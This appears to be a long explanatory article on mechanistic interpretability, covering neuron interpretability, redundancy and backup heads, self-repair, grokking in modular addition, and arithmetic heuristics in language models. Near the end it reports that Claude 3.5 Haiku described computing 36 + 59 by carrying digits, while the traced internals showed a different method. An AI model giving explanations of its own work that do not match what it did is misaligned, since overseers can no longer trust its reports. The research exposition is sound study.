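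*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found that sparse autoencoders, the main practical response to superposition, could split some polysemantic neurons in an image model into features with clearer meanings. But a larger dictionary of features isn't always better. The Google DeepMind essay describes a hypothetical model that represents coloured shapes using six features, three for colour and three for shape. An autoencoder with too many features might instead learn one for each of the nine combinations, and a researcher would then mistake the model's economical code for a list of combinations. The features are also not uniquely determined, as *Methodological disaster zone* notes.

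### The 2026 dispute over readable neurons

By 2023 few researchers expected to learn much from single neurons. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls two results from that year. In one study of a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable on its most generous measure.

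In November 2025 Arora and colleagues showed that neurons had compared poorly with sparse autoencoder features partly because researchers had measured the output of the MLP, where a weight matrix has already mixed the neurons together. Circuits made of the neurons' own activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. A better method for estimating each neuron's effect on the answer closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features.

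They then asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons. The team chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Turning down the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state. These experiments are strong tests of what the neurons do, but the team selected those neurons because their descriptions made sense. The team also acknowledges that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

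Cammarata's claim covers whole networks. In current language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

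The figures depend on how much weight an auditor gives to weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and auditors might disagree about whether these responses serve the same function. Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the 90 percent figure as a rough guide.

Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one meaning and gains related ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". A researcher who sees only the neuron after training may think it has two unrelated functions.

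The essay's best evidence against superposition comes from image models. In InceptionV1, the model in which researchers first studied circuits, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata improved the model's architecture without changing its size or training data, and 99 to 100 percent of those neurons became easy to interpret. Across versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, the smaller networks used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If lack of room caused superposition, they should have packed unrelated things together instead. This is good evidence that poor architecture made InceptionV1 look more tangled than it had to be, but weaker evidence about language models, which have far more to represent than an image classifier.

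In November 2026 Tigges and colleagues published a companion paper on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had a single role or one that was far more important than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic. Given only a neuron's description, a language model was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that activate the neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles the description.

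In a harder test, the team removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that replacing only the strong activations could repair. Predictions from the descriptions can therefore substitute for much of a neuron's function, at least when the neuron is strongly active.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the name John in prompts about who wrote one of the Gospels and in prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs even though its output has one meaning. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. They also moved neurons'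 outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can compare neurons from different parts of a model.

Shone and Dunlap translated outputs into concepts using the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in an intermediate layer affects the model's later output, averaged over many positions in texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens. Such noise could hide a second concept or make one appear where there is none.

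The results support each other less directly than their similar conclusions suggest. Cammarata's 90 percent figure concerns how many functions a neuron has, while the 1 percent figure concerns what it adds at one moment. The John neuron could count as polysemantic in a study of inputs and as clean in a study of outputs.

Cammarata and the team behind the companion paper work at Goodfire, which builds tools for looking inside neural networks and has a commercial interest in showing that people can understand them. That interest doesn't obviously favour neurons over other units. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, presents the company as having disentangled superposition, which Cammarata now considers a misreading.

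Critics soon replied on the forum LessWrong. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argued that the results depend on the texts researchers use. Interpretability matters most when a model does something unexpected, so testingthewaters called for tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. They also suggested judging an explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

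inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the loss may rise by no more than 2.9 percent. Within each of four families of ordinary models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest model and the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

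The same post examines how much the mixture-of-experts result depends on the model's design. Goodfire's figure leaves out the "shared expert", an MLP that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it and ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12 percent of them to stay within the limit, compared with about 8 percent in Goodfire's test. The neurons also look selective partly because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other models of this type, a simple clustering of the same tokens made the neurons look almost as selective.

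This is consistent with the claim that most neurons have one main function, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately. But it shows that being able to interpret each neuron isn't enough to make a model readable. Even if each of 286,000 neurons had a clear label, a person couldn't read all the labels for a single token.

### One job per neuron, many neurons per job

Even if every neuron had only one job, a network could still store its knowledge redundantly, because many neurons could have the same job. The sixteen-neuron code for eight animals is readable and stores every animal twice. If a model has one neuron for an idiom in English and another for the same idiom in French, each neuron has a single job, so counting jobs per neuron won't reveal the redundancy. Superposition, in contrast, can make neurons unreadable without storing anything twice.

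In the Dallas experiment, one of Arora and colleagues' six groups consisted of neurons described as relating to states in general, and it was the only group that never changed the model's top answer when adjusted. Those neurons may hardly matter for the question, or other parts of the model may supply the same information. The neurons' descriptions are consistent with both explanations. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact.

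Some knowledge may have no neuron or direction of its own. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves according to a rule that isn't explicitly stored anywhere in it. A chess program may move its knights correctly because of many separate circuits and heuristics, without any feature for how knights move. Labels for the program's neurons might then describe particular positions and threats, and a researcher who looked for the rule among them would not find it.

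Readable neurons make redundancy easier to test. If two neurons are both labeled "Texas", a researcher can remove each one separately and then both together. If the model still answers correctly when either one is missing but fails when both are, each neuron was a backup for the other.

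## Redundant storage: copies, backups and parallel paths

The test with two "Texas" neurons can show that each compensates for the loss of the other, but not how. Both may do the same job all the time, or one may start working only when the other stops. In engineering, redundancy is usually planned. *A Comprehensive Survey of Redundancy Systems* (2026) defines it as the intentional replication of critical parts so that a system keeps working when some of them fail. For example, an aircraft might carry three identical circuits and use the result that most of them produce. Nobody plans the redundancy in a trained network, and the parts that compensate for each other may not be alike.

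### Four kinds of redundancy

| Kind | How it works | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies | Two or more parts do the same computation on the same input. | Remove one copy and scale up the other to compensate. The output should stay exactly the same on every input. |
| Backups | One part does the work, and another takes over only if the first fails. | Remove the main part and check that the other part's output changes. Then repeat the removal while holding the other part at its usual output. The model should now fail. |
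| Parallel paths | Several parts work at once, and each adds some of the answer. | Remove one part and measure the score, not just the answer. The score should fall by that part's share, and the other parts' outputs should not change. |
| Degeneracy | Parts that work in different ways have the same effect. | Confirm that either part can replace the other, then look for inputs on which only one of the two methods works. |

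The last term comes from biology, where it refers to structurally different elements that perform the same function, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). A hiker who can find north with a compass or by the stars has this kind of redundancy, but the difference between the two methods would show on a cloudy night, when only the compass works.

These kinds of redundancy can overlap, because copies and degeneracy concern how similar the parts are, while backups and parallel paths concern when the parts are active. For example, a backup could be a copy of the main part or use a different method.

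### Three paths and a threshold

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever a score exceeds 3, and three paths each add 2 to that score, for a total of 6. Removing any one path leaves 4, so the model still answers correctly, but removing any two leaves 2, and it answers incorrectly. A researcher who removes one path at a time and records only the answers will conclude that none of the paths matters, although the whole score comes from them.

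Recording the score solves the problem here, because each removal lowers it by 2. Backups are harder to detect. Suppose a main path adds 6 to the score, and a backup adds 5 only if the main path is removed. Removing the main path then lowers the score by only 1, removing the backup alone doesn't lower it, and removing both lowers it by 6.

Joint ablation, which removes several parts at once, can distinguish the two cases. The useful quantity is the interaction:

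interaction = damage from removing both − sum of the damages from removing each alone

The interaction between the main path and its backup is 6 − (1 + 0) = 5. The interaction between two of the parallel paths is 4 − (2 + 2) = 0, because each path contributes the same amount whether or not the other is there.

Parallel paths are redundant only if the score would still be high enough with one of them removed. If the score had to be above 5, all three paths would be necessary.

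Joint ablation is difficult because there are so many combinations to test. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads. Testing every pair takes 10,296 ablations, and testing every group of three takes 487,344. The best-known case of backups in this model involves eleven heads, and there are more than nine quadrillion groups of that size.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

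In 2022 Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". The correct continuation, "Mary", is the indirect object. Three attention heads, which the researchers called name movers, copy the name to the output. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads copied the name instead.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured this takeover by the margin, the logit of the correct name minus that of the competing name. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. When the team removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual outputs, the margin fell by another 0.57,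 so the backups' response helps preserve the answer. The backups also contribute in the intact model, so they are partly parallel paths.

To find backups without trying every combination, the team measured the effect of removing each remaining head, both with the name movers in place and without them, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. In the example above, the backup's effect would grow from 0 to 5. The number of tests increases only in proportion to the number of heads. Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely idle backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in the intact model, even if researchers know its activation, gradient and the effect of removing it alone.

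A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. When the team removed other groups of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than chance. The result therefore depended on removing these particular heads, not on damage in general.

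It requires a researcher to already know the main part, and it gives a score of zero to any parallel path whose effect stays the same, however important that path is. The evidence from less familiar mechanisms is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, the ranking agreed with a separate measure of repair more often than it disagreed, but the average agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect.

A model can have backups for one task and still reuse parts across several tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a 2024 result in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 Small, where the indirect-object task and a task about coloured objects shared about 78 percent of their most important attention heads.

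### Repair without a second copy

Researchers call it self-repair when later parts of a model compensate for an ablation. McGrath and colleagues (2023) studied it by removing whole layers while models recalled facts, and named it the Hydra effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text. They compared the change in the correct token's logit with the head's direct effect, which is what the head adds to that logit apart from its influence on later parts. If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3.

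Many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, showed some self-repair across a million tokens of text. Heads in other models did too. The repair was usually incomplete, and for the same head it varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair comes from LayerNorm, a step that rescales the residual stream according to its overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so LayerNorm enlarges what is left. This offsets part of the loss without storing a second copy of anything. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10 and the missing head contributed 0.5 of it. If the rest becomes 2 percent larger, the logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm may account for 30 percent of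 the repair of direct effects.

Other repair comes from components that normally counteract earlier ones. GPT-2 small has two "negative heads" that lower the logit of a name the model is already predicting. If the name movers add 3 and the negative heads subtract 1 in response, the total is 2. Without the name movers, the negative heads have nothing to suppress, so the total falls by 2 instead of 3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in the indirect-object task to these two heads. The paper also found heads that have no large negative effect in the intact model but begin to contribute after the ablation, which makes them better candidates for backups. Some MLP neurons also erase the output of earlier components, and they erase less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda found that only a few neurons do this on any one prompt, and that the neurons differ between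 prompts.

Self-repair by itself is therefore poor evidence of redundant storage. The sign of each part's contribution helps distinguish brakes from backups. In these examples, a brake's contribution rises from −1 to 0, while a backup's rises from 0 to a positive number because the backup supplies the answer itself.

### Testing circuits that have backups

A faithful circuit can still leave out every backup. To check for this, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from the whole model and from a circuit running alone, then compared how far the margin fell in each. The two drops differed by 0.47 for the main circuit without its backups and by 0.30 for the circuit that earlier researchers had documented. Adding the top eight heads in the new ranking to the main circuit reduced its difference from 0.47 to 0.24.

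Another ranking reduced the difference further, to 0.18. But removing the heads it selected was less similar in effect to removing the known backups, and it disturbed the model more on unrelated text. A set of heads can therefore score well on completeness even when they are the wrong heads.

Brakes, meaning heads that lower a model's margin, cause a similar problem for faithfulness. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how a model learns a labelling task from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 79 heads kept about 60 percent of the model's margin when run alone, while a larger circuit of 189 heads did better than the intact model. Many of the late heads outside the smaller circuit acted, on balance, as brakes. A circuit that leaves out a helpful head and an equally strong brake could therefore get a perfect faithfulness score, because the two omissions cancel out.

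If a model recovers after researchers remove some heads and retrain it, it may be using a second route that already existed or one it learned during retraining. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) distinguishes these cases by preventing training from changing the damaged model's computation. In its test, an existing route handled 1,256 of 1,280 prompts without the removed heads.

Some searches find no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for circuits that represent whether something is alive. In each of four models, the researchers removed a circuit that scored at least 0.85 for faithfulness, then searched what remained. The best new circuit scored 0.0004. This is good evidence against a second compact circuit of the kind their method can find, but it doesn't rule out a backup spread over many more connections. A backup might also have shared a connection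 with the removed circuit, so that removing the circuit disabled both.

### Facts with several sources

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that models answer prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" by adding up the outputs of several independent mechanisms that work in different ways. They call this the additive motif. According to an earlier abstract of the paper, there are four mechanisms, and each may be insufficient alone.

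For example, suppose one mechanism adds 2 to the score of every answer associated with the Colosseum, including Rome, gladiators and Italy, and another adds 2 to the score of every country. Italy gets 4, while Rome and France get 2 each. Each mechanism holds a partial representation that only narrows down the answer. With just these two, the model needs both to pick Italy, so adding parts together doesn't by itself make a fact redundant. A third mechanism that also favours Italy could make one of them dispensable.

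Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the steps that turn the representation of a person, place or thing into one of its attributes. They repeatedly patched activations in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B to find minimal sets of layers sufficient to retrieve each fact. These sets often skipped layers, and a single fact could have several that worked equally well. This is evidence against the common view that a fact is stored in a particular MLP layer. But Hochman and colleagues did not fully measure the redundancy, and they don't know whether the model uses all these paths when its activations aren't patched; some may be unused remnants of training.

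Shone and Dunlap find that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after changes to many neurons, most of which represent related concepts. They conclude that models recall facts through several paths that people can interpret. Earlier researchers had not expected individual neurons to be informative, because facts are spread over many of them.

For the author of the fourth Gospel, the related neurons might concern the Gospels, the apostles and the name John. If so, they would hold different partial representations of the fact instead of exact copies. Or they might represent related concepts without contributing much to the answer. The need to change many neurons is consistent with both parallel paths and backups, which can be distinguished by testing whether the remaining neurons change their outputs when one is removed. In either case, a correct answer after the loss of one neuron is weak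 evidence about whether the model has lost the fact. Shone and Dunlap's companion post reports that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it.

The neuron study by Tigges and colleagues included a joint ablation on a much larger scale. They switched off the weakest activations together, so those activations couldn't compensate for one another, yet the loss hardly rose. Most of the model's performance is therefore unlikely to depend on many weak contributions that single ablations miss. The strong activations could still be redundant among themselves, and the average loss on ordinary text would hardly rise if the ablation removed a rare fact.

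### Why training might produce redundancy

Gradient descent can produce parallel paths without any pressure for safety. Suppose three paths add a, b and c to a score, and training tries to bring the total to 6 by minimizing

(6 − a − b − c)²

The loss depends on a, b and c in the same way, so every step changes all three by the same amount. If they start at zero, each ends at 2, which gives the three paths in the earlier example. A single path that adds 6 would have the same loss, but training stops before reaching it. Real paths contain several weights multiplied together, so a path that starts stronger may grow faster and contribute most of the total.

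This doesn't explain backups so easily. A backup part that never influences the output while the main part works gets no gradient, so training can't improve it. For training to develop the backup, it must be useful on some inputs or at some stage of training.

Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, would provide that opportunity, because the main part would sometimes be missing. It also penalizes a network that relies on a single unit. McGrath and colleagues tested this explanation indirectly and found the Hydra effect in models trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require dropout, though dropout may still increase redundancy.

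Noise is another possible cause of redundancy. If several copies have independent errors, averaging their outputs reduces the total error. But whether this favours copies depends on where the noise is. In Braun and colleagues' digit network, duplicating neurons made noise in the weights more harmful.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves the prediction that earlier layers left in the residual stream. Suppose the ideal score is 8 and each of three layers closes half the remaining gap. They add 4, 2 and 1, for a total of 7. Without the first layer, the other two add 4 and 2, for a total of 6. The score falls by only 1, even though the missing layer had contributed 4 and no layer holds a backup copy of another's work. Rushing and Nanda found preliminary evidence for the hypothesis, but it has not replaced the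 other explanations.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also links redundancy to the fact that networks with different mechanisms can have the same loss, which explains why training can leave redundancy in place. To learn why redundancy appears, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without a suspected cause, such as dropout, and compare how many parts they must remove before each model loses the same knowledge.

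## Arithmetic in trained networks: one rule or many partial rules

Arithmetic is a good test of how networks store knowledge, because people know the short rule and can compare a network's method with it. The best-understood case is the modular addition table, which takes about 62,100 bits as a list but only a few hundred as a program. Small transformers trained on part of such a table first memorize that part, and only much later begin to answer the rest correctly. Power and colleagues reported this delay in 2022 and called it grokking.

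Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes once it has grokked. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until about 10,000 passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100 percent.

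### Addition on a circle

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. If the modulus is p, the number x sits at the angle 2πkx/p, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding the angles for x and y gives the angle for x + y. The angles for x + y and x + y − p differ by whole turns, so they mark the same point on the circle, and subtracting p takes no separate step.

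The network has the coordinates of each point, which are a cosine and a sine, but not the angle itself. It can still add two angles A and B by multiplying coordinates:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B
sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

The attention heads and the MLP carry out this step. The last table of weights then compares the sum with every candidate answer z, using a similar identity for the cosine of a difference. It also adds up the results for all the frequencies the network uses, so the score of each candidate is

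score(z) = Σₖ cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p)

The correct answer to 60 + 50 modulo 97 is 13. With z = 13, x + y − z is 97, so every cosine equals 1, its highest value. The table shows how the other candidates score with different sets of frequencies.

| Frequencies | Score of 13 | Score of 14 | Best wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.998, for 12 and 14 |
| 1, 20 and 35 | 3 | 0.63 | 2.32, for 27 and 96 |
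| 1 to 48 | 48 | −0.5 | −0.5, for every wrong answer |

One frequency would be enough in exact arithmetic, because 13 still gets the highest score. But the network has to turn these scores into probabilities. To put 13 ahead of 14 by 2 logits with a single frequency, it would have to multiply the scores by about 950, which requires large weights and magnifies every small error. With the three frequencies in the second row, multiplying by 3 is enough.

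Nanda and colleagues' network relied on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Of its 512 neurons, 433 mostly followed a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the logits, and replacing the logits with this sum cut the loss on the test pairs to about a fifth of its original value. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while removing all frequencies other than these five lowered it.

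Even this short rule therefore uses partial representations. Each frequency favours the correct answer and some wrong ones, and the wrong ones differ between frequencies. The loss rises when any one frequency is removed, so the network uses all of them. It might still answer correctly without one, however, since the loss also rises when a correct answer becomes less certain.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, examined how neurons that share a frequency work together. Their network also had 512 neurons but learned addition modulo 23, which has only 11 frequencies, so dozens of neurons share each one. These neurons follow the same wave from different starting points, or phases. Each contributes the useful cosine plus unwanted terms that depend on its phase. Because the phases are spread evenly around the circle, the unwanted terms largely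 cancel while the useful ones add up. He, Wang and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among biased voters.

They also prove that if a simplified network whose neurons square their inputs has every frequency and evenly balanced phases, its only errors are extra peaks at 2x and 2y, each half as high as the correct one. When adding 60 and 50 modulo 97, those peaks are at 23 and 3. Each neuron in such a group has its own error, so the neurons are not copies, but losing one of several dozen should disturb the balance only slightly.

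Random starting weights determine which frequency a neuron ends up with. Each neuron begins with a mixture of frequencies, and the one that starts out strong, with its input and output phases nearly aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate. Two networks can therefore learn the same rule using different frequencies. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), the logits of networks that differed only in their starting weights had a correlation of just 0.446. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) notes that most earlier explanations show that waves can represent modular addition, but not why training on the addition table should produce them. The paper tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the data.

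### Why weight decay favours the rule

A network that has memorized the training pairs already has almost no loss on them, so the loss does little to change it further. To see what happens next, Nanda and colleagues repeatedly removed the five frequencies during training and measured how much worse the network did on the training pairs. Removing them should hurt performance if the network uses the rule, but not if it uses a memorized list.

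For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network did not depend on the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it depended on them increasingly, although its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly only after that, as the memorized solution disappeared. For thousands of passes, the network held both the memorized solution and a developing rule that also produced the training answers, but the rule was not apparent from its answers until the memorized solution was nearly gone.

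Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay. A list needs weights for every pair it covers, while the rule needs no more weights for 10,000 pairs than for 1,000, so the finished rule produces the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay therefore penalizes the list more than the rule, although it penalizes a ReLU neuron and two rescaled copies of it equally. With less weight decay, their networks took much longer to grok, and without any form of regularization they didn't grok at all.

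Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak et al., 2026), which presents a learned regularizer that speeds up grokking, notes that other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay, and even while the weights were growing.

It is also unclear how separate the list and the rule are. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) treats them as two families of circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, and hypothesizes that no others matter for the loss in this task. In the network He and colleagues describe, however, all the frequencies in a neuron grow during memorization, and weight decay later prunes the weaker ones. On this account, the early solution is a noisy version of the final one in the same neurons, so a researcher couldn't remove the list without affecting the rule.

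### Clocks and pizzas

Networks can also use the circle in another way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. Ordinary transformers added angles as described above, which the paper calls the Clock algorithm. When the researchers held the attention constant across inputs, the network used a different method, the Pizza algorithm.

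A pizza network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On a twelve-hour dial, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 11 and 5 all add up to 4, and their midpoints lie on the line from the centre towards 2. The midpoint of 10 and 6, which also add up to 4, lies on the same line on the other side of the centre. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices.

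The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the dial, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The formulas for a single frequency show the same weakness:

clock: cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p)
pizza: |cos(πk(x − y)/p)| × cos(2πk(x + y − z)/p)

The extra factor shrinks every candidate's score when x and y are nearly opposite on the circle. For 60 and 12 modulo 97, the factor is 0.016 at frequency 1 but 0.999 at frequency 2, so a second circle can handle a pair that the first can't.

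Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from the trained networks. The pizza network was 32.8 percent accurate with only its first circle and 91.4 percent with three. Its circles work in parallel, and each handles different pairs poorly. If two circles handle a pair well, the network may still get that pair right without one of them, but it has no backup for a pair that only one circle handles.

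The pizza network's number vectors also contained three further circles, arranged to cover the weak pairs of the main three. Alone, they gave 16.7 percent accuracy, and they had little effect on the network's answers. Zhong and colleagues suspect that these circles formed early in training to compensate for the weak pairs, and that weight decay later removed most of their influence. Someone who studied only the number vectors would count six circles, although the answers depend mainly on three.

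*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one method, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller factors to supply exact remainders. But a neuron with frequency 15 responds to roughly every fourth number, which gives an approximate remainder, and groups of neurons with different frequencies together narrow down the answer. At this level of description the two kinds of network match, even though one multiplies coordinates and the other averages them.

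### The bag of heuristics

Those networks had to learn only one table, whereas a language model learns arithmetic from ordinary text along with everything else. Nikankin and colleagues proposed that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics rather than an algorithm or memorized answers. These heuristics are simple pattern detectors, and their many small contributions add up to an answer.

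The arithmetic circuit that the researchers found in Llama3-8B had a faithfulness of 0.96, but it included whole MLPs. To narrow it down, they patched single neurons and ranked them by their effect on the answer. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to keep faithfulness high. This is about 3,200 neurons per operation, or 1.5 percent of the neurons in those layers. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for one operation were not important for the others.

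The researchers then looked at which problems activated each neuron and defined several kinds of pattern by hand. Some neurons respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range, others when it leaves a certain remainder or its digits fit a pattern. They counted a neuron as implementing a heuristic if the problems that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the problems that the pattern should cover. By this test, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons implemented at least one heuristic.

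An invented example shows how such pieces can give an exact answer. Suppose that four heuristics respond to "226 – 68 =", and each adds one point to every number that fits its description:

- between 150 and 180
- between 155 and 160
- ends in 8
- leaves 4 when divided by 7

The correct answer, 158, gets four points, and no other number gets more than two. Each heuristic is only a partial representation, but the set as a whole is redundant. Removing any one heuristic still leaves 158 with the highest score, though removing two may leave it tied.

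The real ablations gave similar results. When the team removed all the neurons of one heuristic type, accuracy on the problems that fit the type fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, so most answers were still correct. Removing neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem lowered accuracy much more than removing as many neurons from heuristics that didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

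To find out why Llama3-8B made mistakes, the team examined 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The incorrect answers involved slightly more heuristics on average, but those heuristics gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons failed to respond to problems they should have covered, and others added too little to the right answer.

In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released checkpoints from different stages of training, the heuristics were already the main mechanism at the earliest checkpoint studied. There was no sign that they had replaced an earlier method, and they accumulated gradually, without a sudden change like the one in grokking.

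The same classification might also fit a network with a compact rule. Most neurons in Nanda and colleagues' network respond to a regular pattern in the two numbers, so a researcher who labelled them one at a time could call that network a bag of heuristics too. One formula describes almost all of those neurons together and predicts the logits for every pair, which shows that the network has a rule. Nobody has found such a formula for the neurons in Llama3-8B, and the model's mistakes are some evidence against one, although a general method carried out imprecisely would also produce mistakes.

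*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues for something closer to a general method. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that several mid-sized language models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines the number's size with its position on circles of different periods. They proposed that the models add numbers with a version of the Clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had already discussed evidence of such periodic patterns, which they regarded as one part of a larger mechanism.

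The two accounts overlap. A circle with a period of 10 encodes a number's last digit, one with a period of 2 encodes whether it is odd or even, and the number's overall size determines its range. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could therefore be described either as a heuristic or as a reading of a circle. The accounts differ on whether a single procedure coordinates these pieces, and labelling the pieces doesn't settle that question.

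Models also learn heuristics of this kind outside arithmetic. Othello players may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs, and a short program can apply this one test to every square in all eight directions. A 2024 post by jylin, JackS, Karvonen and Rager, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, reports that a transformer trained to predict legal moves instead relies on many local rules, each covering a small part of the board. This is closer to the face network with separate steps for each half. Nikankin and colleagues find arithmetic more surprising, because local rules can cover a small board completely, while no single heuristic is likely to work for all sums.

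### Two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024, adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They replaced the model's MLPs with a dictionary of more interpretable features and followed how these features influence one another, using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues.

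The model worked along two paths at the same time. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The first path narrows the answer to a handful of candidates, and the second picks out 95 as the one that ends in 5.

The two paths work in parallel, but they are not redundant because neither can replace the other. If the approximate path failed, the model could compute only the last digit. In this way, the paths resemble the two mechanisms that together select Italy as the country of the Colosseum.

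The researchers also asked the model how it had got its answer, and it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The team found no trace of this school method, and the internal features behind "95" were the same as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that a model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training text. The written explanation is therefore poor evidence about whether the model has a rule or a set of partial rules.

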